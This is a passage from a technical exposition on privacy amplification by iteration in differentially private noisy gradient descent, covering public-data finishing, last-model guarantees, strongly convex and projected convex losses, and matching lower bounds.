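A batch size proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of noisy steps from that batch's step onward, gives every record the same μ. In the example with σ = 2, a μ of at most 0.1 requires ten records in the last step, eight in the one before and six in the one before that, while steps with k of at least 100 can still use one record each. The guarantee for the whole dataset then improves tenfold, and with 1,000 records the number of training steps falls only from 1,000 to 851.

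### Finishing on public data

Another option is to end the pass with m records that need no protection, such as data from volunteers or from a product's developers. Every private record then has at least m + 1 noisy steps from its own step onwards, and

μ ≤ 2L/( σ√(m + 1) ).

With σ = 2, 99 public records reduce μ to 0.1 for every private record. Alternatively, the developer can keep μ = 1 and reduce σ to 0.2. The steps on public data must also add noise, because without it they would only be post-processing.

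Less noise means a more accurate model. Feldman and colleagues consider models within a ball of radius R and assume that the public and private records come from the same population. They measure the *excess loss*, the expected loss on new records minus the smallest possible loss. With n records in total, m of them public, it is at most

(4√2·RL/√n) · √( 1 + 8d·ln(1.25/δ)/(mε²) ).

The factor before the second root is the error from having a limited sample, and the second root is the factor by which privacy increases that error. With 100 weights, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 9,400 public records reduce the second root to 1.4, however many private records there are. Without public data, it would be about 97. The private records still improve the bound. If n is a million, training without noise on the 9,400 public records alone would give a bound about seven times as large.

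Strongly convex losses need far fewer public records. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) shows that the number of additional steps on public data then needs to grow only logarithmically with d.

Later work has made public data less important for this purpose. With growing batches, Feldman, Koren and Talwar achieve an excess loss of order

1/√n + √d/(εn)

without any public records, ignoring factors that depend on δ, L and the size of the domain. Earlier work by Bassily and others had shown that this rate is the best possible, but their algorithm computed many more gradients. The new one computes only n, as many as a single pass without privacy. With a million records, 100 weights and ε = 1, the first term is 0.001 and the second 0.00001, so privacy costs almost nothing up to constant factors.

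### Why the published model has to be the last one

Developers often publish the average of the models from a run, because averaging smooths out the noise. The amplification theorem does not cover this average, and Feldman, Koren and Talwar give an example in which the average is far less private than the last model.

Suppose replacing a record has moved the model by 1, and 1,000 steps follow, each with noise of 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032. The first ten steps use records with zero gradient, so their maps are the identity. All later maps send every model to zero, as a gradient step with η = 1 does for the loss ‖w‖²/2. Every map is nonexpansive. The last model is just the noise added in the last step, so it contains no information about the record.

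The sum of the 1,000 models still contains the displacement ten times, once for each of the first ten steps, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only about 1.2. Dividing the sum by 1,000 scales the signal and the noise equally, so an attacker who sees the average has μ ≈ 8.5 and can almost certainly detect the record. The average includes early models, produced before enough noise had been added to hide the difference.

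Feldman, Koren and Talwar therefore needed an accuracy guarantee for the last model rather than the average. They took it from Jain and others, who had shown that the last model of ordinary stochastic gradient descent reaches the optimal rate if the step sizes shrink suitably.

### Training across many users

In distributed training, each user keeps their own record and sends only updates. Sampling can amplify privacy here only if nobody learns which users took part in a step. An attacker who watches the network can see who is communicating, so all users would have to send messages at every step to hide the sample. Amplification by iteration avoids this because the order of users can be public, as long as the model stays hidden until enough noisy steps have followed.

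Later noisy steps also protect earlier records when the noise per step is small, a setting where sampling gives little protection. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 users, the last user has μ = 20 and no real protection, but the first has μ = 0.63.

If each user adds the noise before sending an update, users also have some protection against whoever collects the updates. The guarantee against someone who sees every message is μ = 2L/σ, which is 1 in the main example, and is known as *local differential privacy*. It is weaker than the guarantee against someone who sees only the final model, for which the table gives smaller values of μ. But it needs only bounded gradients, so it holds even if the loss is not smooth or convex.

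Keeping the model hidden is difficult. Feldman and colleagues note that their assumption that it stays hidden rules out ordinary federated learning, which shares intermediate updates. They suggest cryptographic protocols that let users compute together without seeing the intermediate results.

Later methods hide the model from most users rather than all. In *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (2020), the model travels from user to user along a random path. A user who receives it sees another user's contribution only after several noisy steps by others, so the bound for k later steps applies to what that user sees. The number of steps in between is random, so the proof averages over it using the same rule as for random stopping. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) applies Bok and colleagues' version of the theorem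 to such networks, avoiding the loss from Rényi bounds.

### Many models from the same users

In their 2018 paper, Feldman and colleagues also considered a developer who trains k models on the same n records, for instance to predict different diseases from the same patients' data. Under ordinary composition, the noise for each model has to grow like √k. They showed that with random stopping the noise needs to grow only like √(k/n), up to logarithmic factors, and not at all while k is below roughly n.

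Random stopping helps much more over many independent runs than for a single model. In each run, a given record has only a small chance of being used near the end, and these rare exposures average out across runs. The Rényi privacy losses of the runs add up, and each is about n times smaller than the privacy loss from one exposed step, up to a logarithmic factor.

The constants are large, however. With 1,000 records, L = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires σ ≈ 65 to cover about 1,450 models, while a single model requires only σ ≈ 7.5. Composition for k models requires σ ≈ 7.5√k, which exceeds 65 only when k is more than about 75. For 1,450 models, composition requires σ ≈ 285, more than four times the noise required with random stopping.

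## Strong convexity: a privacy loss that levels off

With full batches and maps that are only nonexpansive, amplification by iteration gave no better bound than composition. For strongly convex losses and step sizes below 2/M, the Lipschitz constant c is below 1, so each step also shrinks the differences left by earlier steps. The sum of these differences stays bounded, and therefore so does the privacy loss.

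### A record used once

In 2019, *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* extended amplification by iteration to keep track of c. Suppose that replacing a record moves the model by s, that the same step adds noise with standard deviation τ, and that one more step follows. The noise already present can hide a part a of the shift. The next map shrinks the remaining s − a to c(s − a), which the new noise has to hide. The total cost is proportional to

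a² + c²(s − a)²,

and the best choice of a reduces this to s²/(1 + 1/c²). The variance of the later noise therefore counts 1/c² times as much as that of the earlier noise. With k noisy steps, including the record's own, the same reasoning gives

μ = s / ( τ·√(1 + c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + … + c^(−2(k−1))) ).

For c = 1, the formula gives μ = s/(τ√k), as before. For c < 1, the terms under the root grow geometrically, so μ falls exponentially with k. The table applies the formula to the earlier one-pass example with 1,000 records, one record per step and σ = 2, where s/τ = 1, but now each record's loss must be strongly convex.

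| Record used at step | Noisy steps from then on | μ for c = 1 | μ for c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.000006 |
| 501 | 500 | 0.045 | 0.0009 |
| 901 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| 997 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The published bound for this case is looser because the 2019 paper replaces the sum with a simpler expression. For the first record, it corresponds to μ ≈ 0.0003, still a hundred times smaller than without strong convexity. Strong convexity doesn't improve the bound for the last record, since no later step shrinks that record's effect.

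### Full batches on a quadratic loss

When every step uses the differing record, a quadratic loss allows an exact calculation. In the earlier example, the differing record has a linear loss with opposite signs in the two datasets. If the developer adds the penalty (m/2)‖w‖², each step multiplies the model by c = 1 − ηm, shifts it by a constant that depends on the dataset, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ = ησ.

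Both runs therefore produce Gaussian models with the same variance. After t steps, the distance between their centres is the gap between two noiseless runs, s(1 − c^t)/(1 − c), and the variance in each coordinate is

τ²(1 + c² + … + c^(2(t−1))) = τ²(1 − c^(2t))/(1 − c²).

Dividing the distance by the standard deviation and simplifying gives

μ = (s/τ) · √( (1 − c^t)/(1 + c^t) · (1 + c)/(1 − c) ).

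As c approaches 1, (1 − c^t)/(1 − c) approaches t and (1 + c)/(1 + c^t) approaches 1, so the formula becomes (s/τ)√t, the result of composition. For any fixed c below 1, μ instead rises towards

(s/τ) · √( (1 + c)/(1 − c) ).

In the running example, (1 + c)/(1 − c) is 199. Publishing the last model after any number of steps therefore loses no more privacy than publishing all the models from a run of 199 steps.

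### From the quadratic to every strongly convex loss

For other losses the models are generally not Gaussian, but Bok and colleagues proved that the same μ is a valid bound for every m-strongly convex, M-smooth loss and every step size below 2/M. Their proof uses the third run described earlier, which they call a *shifted interpolated process*. It coincides with the run on S′ at the start and with the run on S at the end.

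Let w_k be the run on S, with gradient map φ, and let w′_k be the run on S′, with map φ′. The third run u_k starts from the same model as the other two and follows

u_{k+1} = λ_{k+1}·φ(w_k) + (1 − λ_{k+1})·φ′(u_k) + noise,

where the noise is the same as in the run on S. The weights λ lie between 0 and 1. Setting the last weight to 1 makes u_t equal to w_t.

Suppose u_k and w_k are at most z_k apart. Then φ(w_k) and φ′(u_k) are at most c·z_k + s apart, by the argument that gave the recursion for noiseless runs. The weight λ divides this distance into two parts:

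- a_{k+1} = λ_{k+1}(c·z_k + s) is the furthest that the third run departs from an ordinary step on S′.
- z_{k+1} = (1 − λ_{k+1})(c·z_k + s) bounds the distance that remains between the third run and the run on S.

As in the proof for nonexpansive maps, the squares of the a's add up, so μ² = (a₁² + … + a_t²)/τ².

The a's cannot all be small, because the remaining distance has to reach zero at step t. Unrolling a_{k+1} + z_{k+1} = c·z_k + s from z₀ = 0 to z_t = 0 gives

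a_t + c·a_{t−1} + … + c^(t−1)·a₁ = s(1 − c^t)/(1 − c).

The right side is again the gap between two noiseless runs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the squares is smallest when a_k is proportional to c^(t−k), and its minimum is

s² · (1 − c^t)/(1 + c^t) · (1 + c)/(1 − c).

This is exactly the value from the quadratic.

The best departures grow towards the end of the run. When the running example has many steps, the last departure is almost twice the step gap, and the one 69 steps earlier is half as large as the last. Closing part of the distance early would be wasteful, because later maps would have shrunk that part anyway. Nonexpansive maps don't guarantee any shrinkage, so equal departures were best for them.

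As before, projections do not weaken the result.

For step sizes up to 2/(M + m), the constant is c = 1 − ηm and the quadratic attains the bound, so no smaller μ can hold for all such losses. Above that step size, c = ηM − 1 because the model overshoots in the steepest direction. On a quadratic, overshooting flips the sign of old displacements at every step, so they partly cancel the new ones. The formula still holds for these larger step sizes, but Bok and colleagues do not claim that it is optimal.

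### The running example

With c = 0.99 and s/τ = 0.1, the guarantees for the last model are as follows.

| Steps | μ, exact formula | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ, composition | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.96 | 4.2 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.23 | 5.6 | 1.41 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 17.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 6.6 | 10 | 91.8 |

For the first hundred steps the two analyses hardly differ. Composition reaches the limit of 1.41 after 199 steps and then keeps growing.

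A μ of 1.41 is still weak protection, since the balanced test is wrong only 24% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.5, the developer would have to raise σ from 0.02 to about 0.056. Composition would require a σ of 0.4 for 10,000 steps.

The step size cancelled out of the privacy of a single step, but it matters in the long run. Written out, the limit for step sizes up to 2/(M + m) is

μ = (2L/(nσ)) · √( (2 − ηm)/(ηm) ).

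Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 with the same σ raises the limit of the privacy loss from 1.41 to 4.5. The gap between the two runs still approaches 2L/(mn) = 0.02, but smaller steps average the gradient noise over more draws, which leaves less noise in the model. At η = 2/(M + m), about 1.82 here, the limit is (2L/(nσ))·√(M/m), or 0.32, and the model is noisier. A developer who reduces the step size for accuracy therefore has to recompute the privacy guarantee.

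### Noise that builds up and noise added once

On a quadratic with the same curvature m in every direction, noisy training has the same effect as output perturbation. The final model is the result of noiseless training plus Gaussian noise. In the running example this accumulated noise has a standard deviation of

0.002/√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.0142

per weight. The gap between the noiseless runs approaches 0.02, and 0.02/0.0142 is again 1.41. A developer who trained without noise and added noise of 0.0142 at the end would publish a model with the same distribution.

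The methods differ once the curvature varies. In a direction with curvature h, each step shrinks old noise by a factor of 1 − ηh, and the accumulated noise has standard deviation

ησ/√(1 − (1 − ηh)²) ≈ σ·√(η/(2h)) for small steps.

Noisy gradient descent therefore leaves less noise where the loss is steep, though the noise falls off more slowly than in objective perturbation, where it falls as 1/h. The table shows the expected increase in loss, in units of 10⁻⁵, for the three methods on a quadratic with one flat and one steep direction, with each method set to μ = 1.41.

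| Method | Curvature 0.1 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | 1.0 | 10 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Objective perturbation | 1.0 | 0.1 |

All three have the same privacy, because the worst record is one whose gradient points in the flat direction. Objective perturbation is the most accurate, but its guarantee fails if the intermediate models leak, whereas noisy gradient descent still has the guarantee from composition.

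### Following the divergence through continuous time

*Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) gave the first convergent bounds for many full-batch steps, using a different method. It replaces each training step with a continuous motion and tracks how the Rényi divergence between the two runs changes during that motion. The motion resembles *Langevin diffusion*, in which a particle drifts downhill while random noise pushes it around.

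Within each step, both runs first move by the average of the two datasets' gradients. They then drift apart, each by half the difference between the gradients, while the noise builds up gradually. At the end of the step, each model has the same distribution as it would in ordinary noisy gradient descent.

Let q = ησ²/2, so that one step of length η adds noise of variance 2ηq to the model, and let G = 2L/n be the largest difference between the two average gradients. The drift increases the divergence R, and the noise reduces it. If we ignore the reduction, the bound on R grows linearly with time, as under composition. To get a tighter bound, Chourasia and colleagues needed to know how quickly the noise reduces R.

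They used a *log-Sobolev inequality*. A distribution satisfies it with constant κ if every smooth function f with a finite average square obeys

E[f² ln f²] − E[f²]·ln E[f²] ≤ (2/κ)·E[‖∇f‖²].

The left side measures how much f² varies under the distribution. If the inequality holds, f² can vary a lot only if f has steep slopes where the distribution has much of its probability. A Gaussian with variance v satisfies it with κ = 1/v. A distribution made of two clumps that are far apart satisfies it only with a tiny κ, because f can take a different constant value on each clump and change only in the empty space between them.

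For privacy, f is a power of the ratio between the two runs' probability densities. If this ratio varies enough to help an attacker, it must have steep slopes, and Gaussian noise smooths steep slopes quickly. The noise therefore removes more of the divergence when there is more to remove. For bounds proportional to α, this leads to

dR/dt ≤ αG²/(2q) − qκR.

The solution that starts at zero is

R ≤ αG²/(2q²κ) · (1 − e^(−qκt)),

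which approaches a limit at an exponential rate.

It remains to show that the models satisfy the inequality throughout training. A map with Lipschitz constant c turns κ into at least κ/c², and adding independent noise of variance τ² increases 1/κ by at most τ². Together, one step gives

1/κ_{k+1} = c²/κ_k + τ².

This is the same recursion as for the variance on a quadratic loss. Chourasia and colleagues used the simpler constant κ = m/(2q), which holds from the start if training begins at a random Gaussian model with variance 2q/m. They also required a step size below 1/M. After T steps, their bound is

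R ≤ αG²/(mq) · (1 − e^(−mηT/2)).

In the running example q is 0.00002, and the limit is 2α. The exact formula gives αμ²/2 = 0.995α, about half as much. Almost all of the difference comes from the choice of κ, since the long-run variance on a quadratic is about q/m and would allow a κ twice as large. At δ = 10⁻⁵, Mironov's conversion turns 2α into ε = 11.6, compared with 6.6 from the exact formula. The 2021 bound starts at twice the composition bound and is smaller than it only after 319 steps, while the exact formula is below the composition bound from the second step on.

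Chourasia and colleagues also proved a lower bound for the squared-distance loss ½‖w − xᵢ‖², and their upper bound is within a factor of four of it. For small steps and long runs, the exact formula gives about twice their lower bound and half their upper bound.

### The limit of training without end

If noisy gradient descent runs for long enough on a strongly convex loss, the distribution of the model stops changing. For very small steps at a fixed q, this final distribution has a density proportional to

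e^(−F(w)/q),

where F is the average loss. Sampling from such a density is a case of the *exponential mechanism*, an older tool of differential privacy that picks each possible output with a probability that falls exponentially with its loss.

Because the formula for μ holds after every number of steps, it also holds in the limit. Bok and colleagues let the number of steps grow and then the step size shrink, and found that the exponential mechanism is μ-Gaussian private with

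μ = G/√(mq).

The guarantee for the exponential mechanism is 1.414 in the running example, compared with 1.411 for noisy gradient descent with η = 0.1. Quadratic losses attain this guarantee, so it cannot be improved in general. Earlier work had proved it directly, using a geometric inequality about Gaussians.

Some earlier analyses of noisy training started from the privacy of the limiting distribution and added a bound on how far the trained model's distribution still was from it. According to Chourasia and colleagues, this required extremely small steps, and even the best version needed a number of gradient computations that grew with n times the number of weights. A bound that holds at every step does not require a proof that training has converged, and it does not depend on the number of weights.

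On a quadratic loss, Langevin diffusion is known as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The 2019 paper on mixing and diffusion used this process to release a statistic by starting it at the true value, running it for a fixed time and publishing the result. The pull towards the centre shrinks the differences between datasets, so the same privacy requires less noise. The pull also biases the result, but for bounded statistics the error stays bounded however strict the privacy requirement is, whereas the error from plain Gaussian noise grows without limit as the requirement tightens.

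### Small batches in a fixed order

With small batches, most steps do not use the differing record. A simple extension of the 2021 bound ignores this and treats each batch as a separate small dataset. It replaces n with b, which makes the bound (n/b)² times larger. Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, derived a much smaller bound by treating steps that use the record differently from steps that do not.

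A step that uses the differing record adds the usual Gaussian cost to the divergence. In any other step, both runs apply the same map, and the noise only reduces the divergence. Writing v for 1/κ before the step, Ye and Shokri showed that such a step multiplies the ratio R/α by at most

c²v/(c²v + τ²),

although the bound after the step at order α uses the bound before it at a lower order. The factor is the share of the new v that comes from before the step. Early in training v is small, so fresh noise has a large effect. For a record used once, multiplying these factors gives the same privacy loss as the formula at the start of this section. With c = 1, Ye and Shokri recover the one-pass bound of Feldman and colleagues by this entirely different proof.

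Over many passes, v becomes large and the factor approaches c², so the bound still levels off when c < 1. Every record's loss must be smooth and strongly convex, and the step size must be below 2/(M + m). Regularised logistic regression can meet these conditions. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, and scaling each record's features to length at most 1 makes the logistic loss 1-smooth, with gradients no longer than 2.

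Bok and colleagues later applied shifted interpolation to the same setting. With l = n/b batches per pass and E passes, their bound for any record is

μ = (2L/(bσ)) · √( 1 + c^(2l−2) · (1 − c²)/(1 − c^l)² · (1 − c^(l(E−1)))/(1 + c^(l(E−1))) ).

The 1 under the root accounts for the privacy loss from the record's last use, which may come in the final step. The other term covers all earlier uses.

Suppose the running example uses batches of 100 in a fixed order, with σ still 0.02. A pass then has ten steps, and each use of a record has μ = 1. The table compares the bounds for an unlimited number of passes.

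| Analysis | Rényi bound | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Each batch treated as a small dataset | 200α | 296 |
| Ye and Shokri | 1.50α | 9.8 |
| Bok and colleagues (μ = 1.68) | 1.41α | 8.1 |

Composition gives μ = √E after E passes, so μ reaches 10 after 100 passes. The Rényi bounds from the two later analyses differ by only 7%, and most of the difference in ε comes from converting those bounds to ε.

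When passes are longer, the effect of using a record shrinks more before that record is used again. In the one-pass example with single-record batches and σ = 2, a thousand steps separate two uses of the same record. With c = 0.99, the worst record then has μ = 1.00 after any number of passes. Without strong convexity, its μ was 1.41 after 1,000 passes, and composition gave μ = 31.6.

### Shuffled and resampled batches

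Random batches complicate the log-Sobolev argument because they make the final model's distribution a mixture, with one component for every possible sequence of batches. The components can lie far apart, so the mixture may not satisfy the inequality with a good constant even if each component does. Ye and Shokri found that Ryffel and others had overlooked this in an earlier bound and used the constant for full-batch training.

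Their own proof bounds the divergence for each fixed sequence and then averages e^((α−1)R) over the sequences. They apply this to data that the developer shuffles once before training, keeping the same batches on every pass. In the example with batches of 100, shuffling reduces the Rényi bound at order 5 from 7.5 to 6.9. The reduction is small because the one case in ten where the record is in the last batch dominates the average of exponentials.

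If the program instead draws a fresh batch of b records at every step, they bound e^((α−1)R) by numbers S_j that start at 1 and follow

S_{j+1} = (b/n)·e^A·S_j + (1 − b/n)·S_j^(c²), with A = 2α(α − 1)L²/(b²σ²).

The first term covers batches that contain the differing record, and the second covers the others. The recursion levels off only if (b/n)·e^A is below 1, although Ye and Shokri describe the bound as convergent. Otherwise the first term alone keeps S_j from shrinking, and the bound grows without limit. With batches of 100 in the running example, the condition holds only for orders α below 2.7. At α = 2 the bound levels off at 10.6, compared with 3.0 when the data are processed in a fixed order.

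Fresh sampling probably does not leak that much more. Ye and Shokri point out that sampling is known to multiply the privacy loss of a single step by about (b/n)², while their recursion gives a factor of only b/n. Bok and colleagues instead count the privacy loss of sampled steps only in a final stretch of training. They treat everything before it as a bounded distance between the runs, which strong convexity shrinks and later noise hides. Their bound also stays finite as training continues, at any noise level.

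### What the bounded privacy loss buys in accuracy

A developer who fixes ε and δ can use a convergent bound to add less noise. Chourasia and colleagues worked out the resulting accuracy for full batches, measured by the *excess empirical risk*, which is the average training loss minus its smallest possible value. With noise level q and step size at most m/(2M²), it is at most

(2ML²/m²)·e^(−mηT) + 2Mdq/m

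in expectation. The first term is what remains of the initial error after T steps, and the second comes from the noise. Since the privacy bound does not grow with T, the developer can train until the first term is negligible without adding more noise.

For n = 1 million records, 100 weights, L = 1, M = 1, m = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their theorem gives η = 0.05 and about 3,840 steps, with an excess risk of at most 0.000005. This takes about 4 billion gradient computations, while the noisy stochastic gradient descent of Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, which relied on composition, needs on the order of n², or a trillion.

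In general the excess risk is of order

M·d·L²·ln(1/δ) / (m²n²ε²).

The new bound's dependence on d, n and ε matches a lower bound that Bassily and others proved for all private algorithms. It removes a factor of ln²n from the bound for their own algorithm but adds a factor of M/m, so it is an improvement only if the curvature does not vary too much between directions.

If the intermediate models were not hidden, composition over the same 3,840 steps in the example with a million records would require 4.8 times the noise variance of the 2021 bound, and nearly ten times that of the exact formula. This factor grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset, because gradient descent on a strongly convex loss converges exponentially fast and can stop early. Ye and Shokri draw the same conclusion in their title, that private training needs either a hidden state or much faster convergence.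 When training converges within a few passes, composition requires little extra noise, and the convergent bounds matter most when the model keeps improving over a long run.

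## Convex losses on a bounded domain

If the losses are convex but not strongly convex, two runs can drift further apart at every step, as in the example with linear losses. But if every update ends with a projection onto a convex set of diameter D, the runs are never more than D apart, however long training lasts.

Altschuler and Talwar used this fact in 2022 to prove that the privacy loss also stops growing for smooth convex losses. The journal version is *On the Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent for Convex Optimization*, by Altschuler, Bok and Talwar (2024).

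### Counting only the last steps

We first consider full batches. The amplification theorem follows the two runs from the start, where they are identical, but Altschuler and Talwar begin k steps before the end. At that point, we know only that the two models are at most D apart. Their shifted Rényi divergence is therefore zero if the allowed shift is D, because moving every point by at most D can turn one distribution into the other.

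In each of the remaining k steps, the gradient maps add at most s to the shift. The noise on the model has standard deviation ησ and can remove an amount a at a cost of αa²/(2η²σ²). To leave no shift at the end, the amounts must add up to D + ks. Equal amounts are again the cheapest, and they give

D_α(w_T‖w′_T) ≤ α(D + ks)²/(2kη²σ²).

This holds for every k up to T, so we can choose the best one. Expanding the square gives

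(D + ks)²/k = D²/k + 2Ds + ks².

The term D²/k falls as k grows, because more steps share the work of hiding the initial distance. The term ks² rises, because every extra step uses the differing record again. The sum is smallest at k = D/s, where it equals 4Ds. For runs of at least D/s steps, the bound is therefore

2αDs/(η²σ²),

which does not depend on T. Bok and colleagues proved the corresponding Gaussian guarantee, μ² = 4Ds/(η²σ²). Their third run now follows the run on S′ until k steps before the end and then closes a distance of at most D to the run on S.

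Composition gives μ² = Ts²/(η²σ²), which is the smaller bound when T is below 4D/s = 2Dn/(ηL). This threshold does not depend on σ, so adding noise lowers both bounds but does not make the privacy loss level off sooner.

### A finite bound can still be too weak

The table shows μ for the last model in the running example, using whichever bound is smaller.

| Steps | No bound on the domain | D = 1 | D = 0.01 |
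|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 1.41 |
| 100,000 | 31.6 | 14.1 | 1.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 14.1 | 1.41 |

For D = 1, μ² levels off at 200, the value the composition bound reaches after 20,000 steps. This guarantee is too weak to be useful, since it corresponds to ε ≈ 159 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For D = 0.01, μ² levels off at 2 after 200 steps, which gives ε = 6.6 at the same δ. But this domain is only five times as wide as the noise from a single step, so the model can learn very little. Getting μ = 0.5 for any number of steps with D = 1 would require raising σ from 0.02 to 0.57.

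More data strengthens the privacy guarantee, because the limit μ² = 8DL/(ηnσ²) is inversely proportional to n. With a million records, D = 1 and σ = 0.02, μ never exceeds 0.45. However, composition also guarantees μ ≤ 0.45 for up to 20 million full-batch steps, and few developers would train for longer than that.

The developer must choose the domain without looking at the data. Altschuler and Talwar consider this a mild requirement, since accuracy guarantees for convex losses also depend on a similar bound. A developer who does not know the right size can train on domains of several sizes and select a result privately, which increases the privacy loss by a constant factor.

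### Random batches

With random batches, the proof has to combine amplification by sampling with amplification by iteration, and it does so by moving through three scenarios:

- *Different data, same start.* The runs use neighbouring datasets and take all T steps from the same model. This is the case that differential privacy asks about.
- *Different data, different starts.* The runs take only the last k steps, from any two models in the domain. A bound for this case also covers the full run, because after T − k steps both models are somewhere in the domain.
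- *Same data, different starts.* The runs take the last k steps on the same dataset, so only their starting points differ.

To get from different data to the same data, Altschuler and Talwar split the noise. A Gaussian with variance σ² is the sum of two independent Gaussians with variances σ₁² and σ₂², where σ₁² + σ₂² = σ². The part with variance σ₂² hides whether the batch contained the differing record. This is a sampled Gaussian step, and k of them have k times its Rényi cost, Q. The part with variance σ₁² hides the different starting points. Both runs now apply the same nonexpansive maps, so the steps add nothing to the shift, and spreading D evenly over k steps costs αD²/(2kη²σ₁²). The total is

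kQ + αD²/(2kη²σ₁²).

If there is enough noise, Q is at most 8αL²/(n²σ₂²). Splitting the noise equally turns the total into

(α/σ²) · ( 16L²k/n² + D²/(kη²) ),

which is smallest at k = Dn/(4ηL), where it equals 8αDL/(nησ²). This is twice the limit for full batches, and the batch size has again dropped out.

One step of the 2022 proof needs repair because it fixes the values of the noise that hides the sampling and treats the rest of the update as unaffected. In the run on S′, this noise includes the differing record's contribution, so fixing its value gives information about which records were in the batch. The theorem of Bok and colleagues for random batches allows for a gap of 4L/b in the sampled part, compared with 2L/b in the 2022 proof, and gives a bound of the same order.

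The theorem says that for step sizes up to 2/M, the last model is (α, ε)-Rényi differentially private with ε at most a constant times

(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min( T, Dn/(Lη) ).

The result requires σ > 8√2·L/b, which means a noise multiplier above 11.3, compared with 4 in Abadi and colleagues' example. It also limits the order α to a range that depends on the noise and the fraction of the data in each batch. Both conditions come from the simple formula for Q, but a developer can instead calculate Q numerically for any σ and α.

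In the running example with batches of 100, σ has to exceed 0.113. With σ = 0.2 and D = 1, the bound levels off at about 2α, which gives ε = 11.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The composition bound reaches the same Rényi value after about 40,000 steps, or 4,000 passes through the data. Because the threshold is a number of steps, smaller batches reach it in fewer passes, but they also need a larger σ.

### Why the bound cannot be much smaller

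Altschuler and Talwar also proved a lower bound of the same order. Their example has a single weight, confined to the interval from −D/2 to D/2. In one dataset every loss is zero, so the noise moves the weight in a symmetric random walk. In the other dataset one record has a linear loss, which moves the weight right by ηL/b whenever the batch contains that record.

The attacker checks whether the final weight is positive. The symmetric walk starts at the centre, so it ends up positive with probability one half. The biased walk is harder to analyse because it repeatedly hits the walls, so the proof compares it with an auxiliary walk that starts at the left wall, 0.75·Dn/(Lη) steps before the end. The auxiliary walk gets the same pushes and noise but may pass through the left wall, so it is never to the right of the real one. On average the pushes carry it from −D/2 to D/4. If the noise accumulated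 over these steps has a standard deviation of at most about 3% of D, the auxiliary walk ends up positive with probability at least about 0.9, and so does the real walk.

For shorter runs, the result follows from composition. If short runs leaked much less than the formula gives, chaining them would produce a long run that leaks less than the lower bound.

The constants in this proof are far from sharp. The lower bound has a factor of 10⁻⁷, applies at Rényi order 100, and requires D to be at least 1,000 times ηL. The test is also weak because a jump from 0.5 to 0.9 shows only a fixed amount of leakage, while the upper bound grows like 1/σ² as the noise shrinks.

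With full batches, a direct calculation shows that the leakage really does grow. In the earlier linear example, with all other losses set to zero, one run drifts to the left wall and the other to the right wall. After a long run, the distance from the wall roughly follows an exponential distribution with mean η²σ²/s, which is 0.02 in the running example. An attacker who guesses the dataset from the side the weight is on is wrong with probability of about

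e^(−Ds/(2η²σ²)).

For D = 1 this is e^(−25), or about one in 70 billion. The balanced error rate that the Gaussian bound allows shrinks at the same exponential rate, since μ²/8 = Ds/(2η²σ²). Training does expose the record in this example, so the huge μ for the wide domain is not an artefact of the proof.

For D = 0.01 the domain is too narrow for the runs to separate. The same attacker is wrong about 42% of the time, while the bound guarantees only 24%. An older argument about the exponential mechanism, which is the limit of many small steps, shows that the bound is probably loose here for other convex losses too. Across the domain, the difference between the average losses of two neighbouring datasets varies by at most 2LD/n. The exponential mechanism, again with q = ησ²/2, therefore has ε = 2LD/(nq) with δ = 0. For D = 0.01 this gives ε = 1, compared with 6.6 from the convergent bound.

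Bok and colleagues derived a Gaussian guarantee for the exponential mechanism from their own bound, with μ² = 4LD/(nq). On wide domains, this guarantee is stronger against balanced tests than the older result. At small δ, however, the older result always gives the smaller ε, for example 100 instead of 159 for D = 1. But the older result covers only the limit, and Altschuler and Talwar note that some simple random processes are private in the limit but far from private before reaching it.

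### Batches in a fixed order

With cyclic batches, the proof does not need amplification by sampling, so there are no conditions on σ or α. Bok and colleagues' bound for any record, after at least Db/(2ηL) passes, comes to

μ² = 4L²/(b²σ²) + 8DL/(ηnσ²),

if we ignore rounding. The first term is the cost of the record's last use, which may come in the final step, and the second is the full-batch limit.

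In the earlier example with single-record batches, n = 1000, η = 0.1 and σ = 2, a domain of diameter 1 gives μ² = 1 + 0.02, so every record has μ of at most 1.01 after any number of passes. Without the projection, the last record has μ of 1.41 after 1,000 passes. The projection starts to help after about 20 passes. The model is very noisy, though, because each step adds noise of 0.2 per weight and the domain is only 1 across.

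### Decaying step sizes

Developers often reduce the step size during training. If σ stays the same, this makes the convergent bound worse. A smaller step reduces the step gap in proportion to η, but it reduces the variance of the noise on the model in proportion to η². The later steps are therefore less able to hide the distance D. For step sizes proportional to t^(−r), with r between 0 and 1, Altschuler and Talwar obtained a Rényi bound of order

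(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min( T, (Dn/L)·T^r ).

The privacy loss keeps growing after the threshold, but more slowly than under composition.

A decaying step size can also greatly increase the number of steps needed before the convergent bound improves on composition. With η = 0.1/√t and full batches, the running example needs about 34,000 steps for D = 0.01 and more than 300 million for D = 1. With a constant step size, it needed 200 and 20,000.

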